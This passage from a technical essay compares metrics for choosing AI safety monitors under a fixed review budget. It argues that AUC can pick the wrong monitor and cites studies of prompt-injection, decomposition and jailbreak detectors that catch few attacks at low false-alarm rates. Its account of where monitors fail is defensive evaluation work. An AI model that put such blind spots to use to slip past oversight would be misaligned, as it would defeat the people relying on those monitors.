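2. For any pair of costs, some threshold makes this loss as small as possible. It is the score at which the probability of harm equals *C*_f. Above that score, a flag costs less on average than letting the item pass.
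3. People rarely know the costs exactly. They can instead give each possible pair of costs a weight, work out the smallest loss for each pair, and take the weighted average.
4. Each pair of costs has its own best threshold, so weights on costs are also weights on thresholds. If the weight on each threshold is proportional to the number of items that score there, the average smallest loss comes to 2*b*(1 − *b*)(1 − AUC). Ranking classifiers by AUC is therefore the same as ranking them by this average.
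5. The same score can mean a different probability of harm for each classifier. The weights on thresholds therefore correspond to different weights on costs for each classifier.

Hand calls this incoherent. How bad it is to miss a case depends on the problem, so it should not change with the classifier. In one of Hand's examples, two classifiers both have an AUC of 0.75, but AUC implies a probability of about 0.7 that the two kinds of mistake are equally serious for one classifier, and zero for the other. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone. Hand's alternative, the H-measure, fixes in advance how it weights the seriousness of the two kinds of mistake.

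The same problem arises with monitors A and B. Suppose a company thinks missing a harmful conversation is nine times as serious as a needless review. It should then flag every conversation with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, which in the running example means about 4 conversations a day with A and about 70 with B. AUC weights each threshold by the number of conversations that score there, so it gives all ratios of seriousness below nine a combined weight of about 4 in a million for A and 70 in a million for B.

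Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, attribute the problem to Hand's assumption that the operator always chooses the best threshold. They think this is too optimistic, since some users have never heard of ROC curves, and the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. They assume instead that the operator sets the threshold at the score of a random item and that all cost ratios are equally likely. Under these assumptions, neither of which depends on the classifier, expected loss falls linearly as AUC rises. They also point out that nobody disputes AUC as a measure of ranking, which involves no costs.

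Their defence works mathematically, but it describes a strange way to run a monitor. If harmful and benign items count equally, even a perfect ranking loses ¼, on a scale where random scores lose ½, because most of the random thresholds are in bad places. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also study a more sensible operator, who knows the costs of a miss and a false alarm, and flags a share of items equal to the miss's share of their combined cost. This reduces the expected loss by 1/6, and AUC is again the right measure. But it still requires every share from 0 to 100% to be equally likely.

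Hand and Anagnostopoulos show that Hand's objection doesn't depend on costs. The same problem arises if you average the share of correct decisions over thresholds, as long as each decision depends only on that item's own probability. They consider AUC coherent, however, when a team can investigate only a fixed share of items. The probability of harm at the cut-off should then be allowed to vary between classifiers, because the share stays the same. AUC is coherent in this case because it uses the same weights on shares for every classifier.

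Hand and Anagnostopoulos still think that AUC is the wrong measure for screening, because its weights are unrealistic. Using it would mean believing that you are as likely to investigate almost everyone as hardly anyone. And if the share is known, there is no need to average at all. They recommend measures based on counts at the known threshold, such as recall and precision. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, reach the same conclusion: precision or recall among the top *K* items if the budget *K* is known, and AUC only if *K* is unknown or varies. (With *K* fixed, precision and recall always rank monitors in the same order, since each is the number of harmful items found divided by a constant.)

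Hand's original objection mostly doesn't apply to a team with a fixed budget, because the budget determines how many conversations to review whatever the misclassification costs are. The problem for such a team is that AUC averages evenly over every budget, from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything. Uncertainty about the budget does little to justify using AUC. A team that expects to have between 500 and 2,000 reviews a day needs to know how monitors perform at false-positive rates of roughly 0.05% to 0.2%. Over that range, A's recall rises from 10% to 19% and B's from 44% to 52%, so B is better throughout. Partial AUC can average over a narrow range like this one.

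### When the higher AUC is a safe choice

AUC ranks two monitors correctly if one ROC curve lies above the other everywhere. The monitor with the upper curve then has the higher AUC and also finds more harm at every review budget. At the same false-positive rate, it flags more harmful conversations than the other monitor and equally many benign ones. If this takes it over budget, the team raises its threshold until the total fits. Reviewers then see fewer benign conversations than they would with the other monitor, which leaves room for more harmful ones.

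This holds, for example, when all the monitors have scores like A's, with the same standard deviation for harmful and benign conversations. Moving the two average scores further apart raises the whole curve, so these monitors' curves never cross, and AUC alone determines recall at any false-positive rate.

You cannot tell from two AUCs whether the ROC curves cross, and Hand gives a reason to expect that they often do. Developers usually improve a classifier in small steps, so they compare versions that perform about equally well. When two curves are close together, one is unlikely to be above the other everywhere. Hand also cites a 1998 study by Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi, who compared several classifiers on ten data sets and found one that was best everywhere on only one data set. That evidence is old and does not involve AI monitors, but it suggests that crossing is normal. Bradley has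 since proposed a statistical test that can detect a difference between two curves even when they cross and have similar areas. A team with a known budget only needs to know which curve is higher at its own operating point.

When two monitors' curves cross, the one with the higher AUC can be worse at the review budget. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* gives an example from hospitals. The study used records from 85,160 patient encounters at NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals to compare two models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A widely available model from the software company Epic had an AUC of 0.826, and a model the researchers trained had an AUC of 0.806. The researchers then simulated shifts in which a physician assistant could check on only some of 200 patients. When there was time for 10 to 30 patients, the physician assistant found 13% more sepsis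 cases on average, and up to 23% more, with the lower-AUC model.

This tests a review budget only indirectly, because some of the simulated checks went to patients whom the model had not flagged, so the assistant did not simply work down a ranked list. The researchers also say they included their own model to show that such a reversal can happen, so the case doesn't show how often it does. Still, the reversal appeared at review rates of 5% to 15%, far higher than the 0.1% in the running example, and with a gap in AUC nearly twice the one between A and B.

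Even when AUC ranks monitors correctly, teams can't tell from it how much harm they will find. AUC always correctly ranks monitors with scores like A's, and the table shows recall for such monitors at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| AUC | Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 22% |
| 0.98 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 58% |
| 0.999 | 90% |

A small increase in AUC, from 0.95 to 0.99, multiplies the number of harmful conversations found by more than two and a half. These figures hold only for this shape of curve. For example, Monitor B, with an AUC of 0.910, finds more harmful conversations than the monitor in the table with an AUC of 0.98.

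AUC does not measure precision either, because precision depends on the base rate and AUC does not. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, estimates that if a tool has an AUC of 0.70, about 70% of its flags are correct when half of the people it assesses go on to be violent, but only about 10% are correct when 3% do.

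## How AUC and low-false-alarm recall compare in tests of real monitors

Monitors A and B are invented, but several research groups have published both AUC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate for real monitors. We can use their results to see how much recall comes with a high AUC, and how often the monitor with the highest AUC also has the highest recall. Most of these tests allow false-positive rates of 1% to 10%, which is 10 to 100 times what a team with 1,000 reviews for a million conversations can handle.

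### What an AUC above 0.9 buys

Gao tested monitors on four tasks and fixed every threshold before looking at the test data. One task was to recognise high-stakes messages from users, and another was to predict whether the model Llama 3.2 3B would refuse a request. Gao compared a monitor that saw only the text, a probe on the model's activations, and a combination of the two. The combination had the highest AUC on both tasks.

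| Task | AUC | Recall, 5% budget | Actual false-positive rate | Recall, 10% budget | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |

The monitor caught 64%, far less than the 96% a reader might expect from misreading its AUC of 0.957 as a catch rate. The threshold accounts for part of the shortfall. Gao wanted 95% confidence that the false-positive rate would stay within the 5% budget, and with only 69 benign messages to set the threshold on, that required a wide safety margin. The resulting threshold flagged only 0.7% of benign test messages.

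A recall of 64% is good at a rate that low. If the scores were spread like monitor A's, with the same standard deviation for both classes, an AUC of 0.957 would give about 48% recall. The same calculation for refusals gives 57%, but the real monitor caught 72%. So both monitors did better at the left end of the ROC curve than you would expect from their AUCs.

They still missed Gao's target of 80% recall at both budgets. For refusals, the probe on its own also had 71.9% recall at the 5% budget, and removing the safety margin would have raised that only to 74.8%. Of the 969 requests in the refusal test, 207 appeared in the training data, but this made little difference. On the other 762, the AUC was 0.943 and recall was 70.7%.

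A third task was to predict when a web agent would fail at jobs in customer-management software. The probe's AUC was 0.874, but Gao reported no recall because the 23 independent benign examples for setting a threshold were too few for either budget.

### Runs and cases on AgentDojo

Gao's most striking result comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The monitor scored the agent just after it had read the hidden instructions, to predict whether the agent would obey them. Gao ran each case ten times because the same agent may obey on one attempt and not on the next. One probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUC of 0.922 but, at the threshold for a 5% budget, detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

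This result is weaker evidence against AUC than it looks, because the AUC compares single runs while the detection figure counts cases. A case counts as a false alarm if any of its harmless runs scores above the threshold, so avoiding one requires a threshold above the highest score among as many as ten harmless runs. Gao computed AUC by case for three other monitors on the same data, and it was only 0.79 to 0.80. Much of the gap between 0.922 and zero may therefore come from the switch from runs to cases.

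The thresholds also transferred badly from the calibration cases to the test cases. The averaging probe's thresholds were stricter than necessary. It raised no false alarms at either budget, and even at the 10% budget it found only 4 of the 38 cases. At the 10% budget, the other three monitors each raised false alarms on 14 or 15 of 75 cases (18.7% to 20.0%). Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms would happen only about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same population. AUC cannot reveal this kind of failure because it doesn't involve a threshold.

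At those inflated false-alarm rates, the three monitors detected 20 to 22 of the 38 cases, but at the 5% budget they detected one or two. Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases and calls the evidence insufficient, so the exact recalls deserve little weight. According to Gao, *PrefixGuard* (2026), which presents a method for building monitors that watch agent runs in progress, also showed that monitors that rank runs well may still give poor warnings at low false-alarm rates.

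### At a 10% budget, the rankings mostly agree

Pramod and colleagues found much less conflict between the two measures. Their benchmark has about 6,200 agent transcripts and covers two attacks: prompt injection and decomposition, in which a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. They tested 17 monitor configurations, most of them general-purpose language models with different prompts, and reported the highest recall each could reach without flagging more than 10% of benign transcripts. These are some of the results for decomposition, with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor:

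| What the monitor does | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole conversation and judges its overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% |
| Picks out suspicious quotes, then judges the quotes | 0.953 | 93.2% |
| Reads the whole conversation and rates the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% |
| Reads the whole conversation and estimates the probability that the latest action is malicious | 0.911 | 93.7% |
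| Reads and rates only the agent's latest message | 0.904 | 78.4% |

The monitor with an AUC of 0.911 caught slightly more than the one with 0.953. This is a reversal, but a tiny one, worth about 5 of 1,059 harmful transcripts. (The two measures also cover slightly different transcripts. Another 105, in which the agent took no concretely harmful action, count towards AUC but not recall.)

The last two rows are more worrying for someone who relies on AUC. The AUCs are 0.904 and 0.911, which most people would treat as a tie, but the monitor with the higher AUC has recall more than 15 points higher.

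Pramod and colleagues also ran their three main configurations on other language models, which allows 19 comparisons, each between configurations of one model on one attack. In 18 of them, the configuration with the highest AUC also had the highest recall or tied for it. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B on decomposition, where the difference was about 3 of 512 transcripts. When all 14 prompted configurations of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 are included, the configuration with the highest AUC had lower recall than another configuration in two of four comparisons, again by a handful of transcripts.

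AUC also exposed monitors that failed completely on a new attack. The configuration that judges overall intent had the best AUC on decomposition, but on prompt injection its AUC fell to 0.521, close to random. Every injection transcript contains the hidden instructions, including the benign ones in which the agent ignores them, and the monitor reacted to the instructions themselves. When the researchers told the same model to rate only the agent's latest action, its AUC was 0.985 and its recall 99.7%, a difference large enough to show up in almost any metric.

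This agreement may not hold at a realistic review budget. A 10% false-positive rate would send 100,000 benign conversations a day to the team in the running example. At 2%, five of the six results for the main configurations on Gemma 4 are missing, because no threshold flags so few benign transcripts. Coarse scores can cause problems even at 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave whole-number scores, had an AUC of 0.945 on decomposition but a recall of only 55%.

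The quote-picking monitor built on Qwen3.6 had an AUC of 0.919 and caught 86% of decomposition attacks within the 10% budget. When Pramod and colleagues instead set a stricter threshold using a separate sample of benign transcripts, the monitor flagged only 1.3% of the benign test transcripts and caught 54% of the attacks.

If a flag is supposed to stop the agent, AUC and recall can both mislead, because neither measures when the flag comes. Pramod and colleagues checked whether each monitor's first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. For the Gemma monitor at the top of the table, the first flag fell in that window in only 17% of harmful transcripts, compared with 50% for the quote-picking monitor. Most of the other flags came too early, often while the agent was still making preparations.

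### At 1%, the rankings come apart

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Beyond AUROC*, comparing five detectors of jailbreak attempts. Four of the detectors use signals from inside the model under attack, including an ordinary linear probe and MTK, which tracks layer by layer how close a prompt's activations are to those of known benign and malicious prompts. The researchers set thresholds on real users' prompts and tested every detector on four open models and twelve families of attack.

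| Model under attack | Detector with the highest AUC | Its recall at 1% | Detector with the highest recall at 1% | Its recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Linear probe (0.950) | 36.3% | Linear probe (0.950) | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | MTK (0.962) | 17.4% | Linear probe (0.938) | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | MTK (0.943) | 16.0% | Linear probe (0.881) | 28.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | HiddenDetect (0.930) | 26.8% | MTK (0.912) | 36.9% |

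The numbers in brackets are AUCs, averaged over the attack families like the recalls. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector with the highest AUC is not the one that catches the most attacks on three of the four models. Choosing a detector for each model by AUC would give an average recall of 24%, compared with 36% when choosing by recall at that rate. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector with the highest AUC also has the highest recall on every model except Vicuna, and choosing by AUC lowers average recall by less than one percentage point.

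The Vicuna result at 1% is the least certain. MTK's threshold flagged 2.0% of the benign test prompts and HiddenDetect's flagged 0.6%, so MTK may have won partly because it was allowed more false alarms. Each rate comes from 500 prompts, so 1% is only five prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a ranking of detectors, because they had to adapt some detectors to models or tasks that the original code did not cover. But the reversals on Llama 3 and Mistral are large, and the false-positive rates there are nearly equal.

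The fifth detector shows that AUC can be a poor guide to the left end of the curve. It measures perplexity, which is how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. On Llama 2 its AUC was 0.574, barely better than random scores, while MTK's was 0.935. Yet at the 1% budget it caught 17.1% of attacks, compared with 12.5% for MTK, and raised fewer false alarms. Perplexity is useless against jailbreaks written in fluent prose, but it caught every attack in the SAA family, which appends an optimised string to the request. The detector resembles an extreme version of monitor B because it ranks blatant attacks at the top and scatters many of the others through the ranking.

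MTK had the reverse problem with the same family. On Llama 3, its AUC for SAA attacks was 0.918, but it caught only 1 of 500 at the 5% budget. A detector with that AUC and scores spread like monitor A's would have caught more than half. The SAA prompts scored higher than most benign prompts but just below the threshold. The same thing happened less severely on Llama 2, where recall for SAA rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A detector with such a curve has an AUC close to 1, even though a team with a 5% budget would miss almost all the attacks.

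Recall can also change drastically while AUC stays about the same. MTK relies on a bank of example prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew different examples for Mistral, MTK's recall for SAA attacks ranged from 0% to 100%, while its average AUC over all families changed relatively little.

Other detectors have also had near-zero recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the existing methods it compares caught few attacks at that rate, and often almost none, because many jailbreaks had scores too similar to those of safe inputs.

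### Below 1%, recall at 1% can mislead too

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, measured prompt-injection detectors at false-positive rates as low as 0.05%. Few other comparisons include the rate in the running example. They built their own detector, also called PromptShield, on several language models of different sizes. PromptGuard, from Meta, and InjecGuard are older detectors.

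| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield on FLAN-T5-large | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| PromptShield on FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| PromptShield on FLAN-T5-small | 0.942 | 7.6% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |

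The same detector ranks first in every column, but even with an AUC of 0.998, it misses a third of attacks at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Further down the table, AUC is a poor guide to recall at low false-positive rates. FLAN-T5-small has an AUC of 0.942 and InjecGuard 0.765, yet InjecGuard catches more attacks at every false-positive rate shown, and nearly three times as many at 1%.

Jacob and colleagues use PromptGuard and InjecGuard to illustrate the shortcomings of AUC. PromptGuard has the higher AUC, but InjecGuard has higher recall at a 1% false-positive rate. However, their results also show PromptGuard ahead at 0.1% and InjecGuard ahead at 0.05%. Of the two larger FLAN-T5 models, the base model has higher recall at 1%, while the large one has the higher AUC and higher recall at 0.1%. A team that can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 0.1% would therefore choose better within each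 pair by AUC than by recall at 1%, a rate ten times too high for it.

These small differences may not be reliable, though. The test set had about 24,000 examples, so a false-alarm rate of 0.05% means at most 12 false alarms. Jacob and colleagues also set the thresholds on the test data, and they say that in retrospect they should have used separate data.

The choice of test data can also affect results far more than the choice of metric. Meta reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Using different test data, Jacob and colleagues found that it caught 12.8% at almost the same false-positive rate.

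### Detectors of machine-written text

Detectors of text written by language models must also keep false alarms rare, because a false alarm can mean wrongly accusing a student of cheating. Researchers often report both AUC and a measure of performance at low false-positive rates, so their results allow some further comparisons of the two.

*DetectAnyLLM* (Fu, Guo and Li, 2025) tested twelve detectors in six settings. The paper's own detector came first in all six on both AUC and recall at a 5% false-positive rate, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.95 and recalls of 76% to 78%. Second place was less clear on text that models had written from scratch, where ImBD had a much higher AUC than Fast-DetectGPT (0.860 against 0.777) but slightly lower recall (40.7% against 43.1%). DetectGPT, an older method, had an AUC of 0.640 on the same text but caught only 2.8% of it, less than the 5% or so that random scores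 would have caught.

*Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) compares seven detectors by AUC and by a weighted AUC. The weights shrink as the false-positive rate rises, so that half of the total weight falls on rates below 5%. The two measures disagree on the best detector in four of 16 combinations of language model and rewriting method, including three of the four in which the text had not been altered to evade detection. For example, on text from Llama 3.1 8B, Binoculars has a higher AUC than Fast-DetectGPT (0.954 against 0.946) but a lower weighted AUC (0.740 against 0.803). The weighted measure still doesn't closely reflect performance under a tight review budget, because only about 1.4% of its weight falls on false-positive rates below 0.1%.

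### Training for the left end of the curve

Training a monitor for the false-positive rates that the budget allows might improve its recall at that budget. Gao tried this with the refusal probe, training it to maximise partial AUC for false-positive rates from 0 to 10%. AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% budget rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, so a developer choosing by AUC would have rejected the version with higher recall at the budget. The actual false-positive rate also fell, from 8.7% to 6.7%, so the extra recall didn't come from a looser threshold.

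A second version, aimed at the 5% budget, cut recall at that budget from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao had already seen the test results before trying either version, and calls the experiment exploratory. The experiment is an example of AUC and recall moving in opposite directions, but it is weak evidence that training this way is a good idea.

### How often the highest AUC picks the wrong monitor

Pooling the results that report recall at a fixed rate gives a rough count of how often the monitor with the highest AUC also has the highest recall or ties for it. Each comparison in the table covers one set of monitors on one test. For Pramod and colleagues, the count uses only the 19 comparisons of their main configurations.

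| False-positive budget | Studies | Comparisons | Highest AUC was the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Gao; Pramod and colleagues | 22 | 2 |
| 5% | Gao; Fu and colleagues; Tehabsim and colleagues | 13 | 1 |
| 1% | Jacob and colleagues; Tehabsim and colleagues | 5 | 3 |

Both wrong choices at a 10% false-alarm rate involve trivial differences, about three transcripts on Llama 3.1 70B and two cases on AgentDojo. The three wrong choices at a 1% rate, on Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, involve large differences.

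There are only five comparisons, and four of them come from one study that used the same detectors and attacks each time. That study also provides the best evidence that AUC ranks detectors less accurately when review budgets are tighter. It tested five detectors on each of four models, which gives ten pairs of detectors per model and 40 in all. AUC puts 4 of these pairs in the wrong order for recall at a 5% false-alarm rate, and 10 in the wrong order at 1%.

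The count may also make AUC look too good. Both Fu and colleagues and Jacob and colleagues introduced a detector that beat all its rivals, and when one detector is far ahead, almost any metric will rank it first. Without the new detectors, the one with the highest AUC is the wrong choice in 3 of 13 comparisons at 5% and in 4 of 5 at 1%. At 0.1%, only Jacob and colleagues report figures, and the detector with the highest AUC also catches the most, whether or not the new detectors are included.

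## Choosing a metric that matches the budget

AUC often picked the wrong monitor at tight budgets, but several popular alternatives have problems too. In *Selecting a classification performance measure*, Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) scored four classifiers on two data sets with ten measures, and found that their ranking changed radically from one measure to the next. They complain that researchers often choose a measure because others in their field use it.

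The invented monitors A and B show how much the choice of metric matters when a team can review 1,000 of a million conversations and 100 of the million are harmful.

| Metric | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.910 |
| Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 14% | 48% |
| Precision in the top 1,000 | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| Mean recall at false-positive rates from 0 to 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Standardised partial AUC over the same range | 0.55 | 0.71 |
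| Precision-recall area, 1 in 10,000 harmful | 0.009 | 0.32 |
| Precision-recall area, half harmful | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Net benefit of 1,000 reviews, if a find is worth 200 wasted reviews | 9 finds | 43 finds |
| F1 for the top 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Recall × specificity, at each monitor's best threshold | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Every metric except AUC puts B ahead, but two of them make the monitors look almost equal.

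### Recall and precision at the budget

The simplest choice is to measure recall at the team's own operating point. The team can do this in two ways, depending on what it holds fixed.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the height of the ROC curve at one chosen rate *F*\*. It doesn't depend on the base rate, so it works on test sets with a far higher share of harmful cases than real traffic. It fails if *F*\* is not the rate the team will use. If a team's review budget allows a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, recall at 1% can be as misleading as AUC, as it was for some of the prompt-injection detectors.

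The other way is to fix the number of reviews, *K*. If the test traffic contains *H* harmful items and *h* of them are in the top *K*, then

$$\text{recall in the top } K = \frac{h}{H}, \qquad \text{precision in the top } K = \frac{h}{K}$$

Precision is the share of reviewed conversations that are harmful. With A, reviewers read about 73 conversations for each harmful one they find, and with B about 21. B's precision of 4.8% is nearly half the maximum possible here, which is 10%.

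Because precision depends on the base rate, it is a poor way to compare different months or different services.

Top-*K* metrics also need test data with a realistic base rate. If the test set has extra harmful items, a team can instead read off the recall *R* where the ROC curve crosses its budget line and estimate the precision as *bRN*/*K*, where *N* is the number of items in live traffic and *b* is its estimated base rate.

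### Partial AUC

Partial AUC keeps only the left end of the area under the ROC curve, up to a false-positive rate of β:

$$\text{pAUC} = \int_0^{\beta} \text{ROC}(u)\,du$$

For β = 0.1%, this is about 0.00009 for A and 0.00043 for B. Dividing by β gives mean recalls of 0.09 and 0.43, which are easier to read.

Many researchers instead use a standardised version, which *pROC*, a software package for ROC analysis, offers as an option:

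$$\text{standardised pAUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{pAUC} - \min}{\max - \min}\right)$$

Here "min" is the area under the diagonal over the same range, β²/2, and "max" is the area for a perfect monitor, β. Random scores get 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1, as with ordinary AUC. But people will also read the values in between as they would an AUC. A's mean recall in this range is about 180 times that of random scores, yet A's 0.55 looks barely better than guessing. When β is this small, standardised partial AUC is almost exactly halfway between the mean recall and 1, so you may as well report the mean recall.

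Partial AUC suits a team that knows the most it could review but not how much it will. However, *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that the range chosen for partial AUC can strongly affect a comparison, and that the comparison may lack the statistical power to detect real differences. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes an example in which one person read CT scans with and without the patients' clinical history. The two ROC curves differed significantly at a false-positive rate of 10%, but not on average over the range from 0 to 10%.

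A range that starts at zero also includes budgets smaller than the team's. With β = 0.1%, half the weight falls on budgets below roughly 500 reviews. A team that can always do at least 500 reviews should start the range at that budget.

### The dispute over precision-recall area

People who distrust AUC for rare events often recommend the area under the precision-recall curve, also known as AUPRC or average precision. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. The area is close to the average of the precision values measured at each harmful item's place in the ranking:

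$$\text{average precision} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{i}{k_i}$$

where *k*ᵢ is the rank of the *i*-th harmful item from the top.

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated a classifier on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, then on 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives. At one threshold it found 500 positives both times, but the false positives rose from 160 to 1,600. The ROC curve stayed the same, while precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. They also simulated two classifiers that both had an AUC of 0.8, although one was much better at the top of the list. Only the area under the precision-recall curve distinguished them.

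They found a similar pattern with real gene-finding software. On one test set, two programs had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.991. The program with the lower AUC had the larger area under the precision-recall curve, 0.976 against 0.945, and also appeared to do better at the left end of the ROC curve.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects the general claim that area under the precision-recall curve is the better metric whenever positives are rare. Of the 424 papers it found making this claim, 167 gave no citation and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

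Their argument starts by writing both areas as averages over harmful items. Pick a harmful item at random and set the threshold *t* at its score. Let *F*(*t*) be the false-positive rate there and *q*(*t*) the share of all items above it. Then

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - E[F(t)], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-b)\,E\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{q(t)}\right]$$

The only difference that depends on the monitor is the division by *q*(*t*), which makes false positives near the top of the list count for more. McDermott and Zhang's group also prove that correcting a single mistake, by swapping a benign item with the harmful item ranked just below it, raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the list but raises precision-recall area more near the top.

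Precision-recall area emphasises the top of the list, which suits a review team. With a realistic base rate, B scores 0.32 and A scores 0.009. But the metric gives most weight to the very top, while the team reads the first 1,000 conversations whatever their order. Suppose the first conversation on the list is benign and the second is harmful. Swapping them adds 0.005 to the area but doesn't change what the team finds. Now suppose conversation 1,000 is benign and conversation 1,001 is the 48th harmful one. Swapping these gives the team one more find but adds only about 0.0000005 to the area.

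Choosing by precision-recall area can therefore lead to the wrong monitor. The metric mostly reflects review budgets far smaller than this team's, whereas AUC mostly reflects far larger ones. More than nine-tenths of B's precision-recall area comes from thresholds that flag fewer than about 125 conversations a day. A third monitor that ranked 40 harmful conversations at the top and the other 60 at random would have an area of about 0.40, higher than B's 0.32. But in 1,000 reviews, the team would find 40 harmful conversations with that monitor and 48 with B.

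The area also changes with the base rate of the test set. Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that random scores give an area equal to the base rate, so 0.5 is no better than chance on a balanced set but far better than chance on live traffic. On a test set that is half harmful, A and B get 0.92 and 0.93. A team that saw those scores might choose the cheaper monitor and lose more than two-thirds of the harmful cases it would otherwise have found. The team could correct for this by using Bayes' theorem to recalculate precision at each threshold with the live base rate before taking the area.

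McDermott and colleagues also worry about fairness. If harm is more common in one group than another, the corrections that raise precision-recall area most tend to be in that group. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing changes by precision-recall area improved the ranking mainly in the 5% group, while choosing by AUC improved both about equally. The effect was milder in real data and grew with the gap in base rates. For a monitor, the groups might be types of misuse, and choosing by precision-recall area could favor detecting common scams over rare attempts to make weapons. Counting finds in the top 1,000 has a similar bias, because every find counts the same.

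McDermott et al. recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups isn't a concern, such as when choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. A review queue is similar, but if the number of tests or reviews is known, recall at that number is a more direct measure.

### Net benefit and the H-measure

Recall tells a team which monitor to use but not whether the reviews are worth doing. Net benefit does, by putting finds and false alarms on one scale. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, derive it from the costs of each outcome. If reviewing a harmful item is worth *B* and reviewing a benign one costs *C*, then the net benefit per item, measured in finds, is

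$$\text{net benefit} = bR - (1-b)F \cdot \frac{C}{B}$$

Suppose finding one harmful conversation is worth 200 wasted reviews. In a day of 1,000 reviews, monitor B finds 48 harmful conversations and wastes 952 reviews, so its net benefit is 48 − 952/200, or about 43 finds. Monitor A's is about 9. If a find is worth only 20 wasted reviews, B's net benefit is close to zero and A's is about −36, which is worse than reviewing nothing.

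Flores and colleagues show that net benefit ranks monitors in the same order as recall when the number of reviews and the costs are fixed, so it doesn't help choose between A and B. It is more useful for deciding how many reviewers to hire. At the 1,000th review, the next conversation on either monitor's list has about a 1 in 160 chance of being harmful. If finding a harmful conversation is worth more than 160 wasted reviews, the team should be bigger.

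The weak point is *B*/*C*, which someone has to choose. The H-measure, Hand's replacement for AUC, averages over many possible values instead. As in Hand's analysis of AUC, scale the costs so that a false flag costs *c* and a miss costs 1 − *c*, and let *L*(*c*) be the smallest expected loss that any threshold gives. With *L*₀(*c*) for the same loss when the scores are useless, and a fixed distribution *w*(*c*) of costs,

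$$H = 1 - \frac{\int L(c)\,w(c)\,dc}{\int L_0(c)\,w(c)\,dc}$$

Using the same distribution for every classifier avoids Hand's objection to AUC, but someone must still choose that distribution. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) recommends reporting results under two distributions, one chosen for the problem and one standard default. The default for rare classes is a Beta(1 + *b*, 2 − *b*) distribution, whose most likely value of *c* is the base rate. In the running example, that value makes a miss 9,999 times as serious as a false flag.

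This distribution is very wide, which makes it less suitable for rare harm than it sounds. About 81% of its weight falls on values of *c* above 0.1, where a miss is less than nine times as serious as a false flag. At those values, the best threshold would flag far fewer than 1,000 conversations a day with either monitor. A budget of 1,000 makes sense only if *c* is about 0.006 or less, and the default gives such values about 1% of the weight. The H-measure suits a team that decides about each item on its own merits and knows roughly how serious a miss is compared with a false flag, but it fits a fixed quota badly, at least with the default weights.

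### F1 and the g-mean

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2h}{K + H}$$

With *K* and *H* fixed, F1 increases with the number of harmful conversations found, so it ranks monitors exactly as recall does. But F1 can mislead because people usually report it at the threshold that maximises it. At that threshold, B flags about 45 conversations a day, 28 of them harmful. This leaves about 955 reviews unused, which would have found another 20 harmful conversations.

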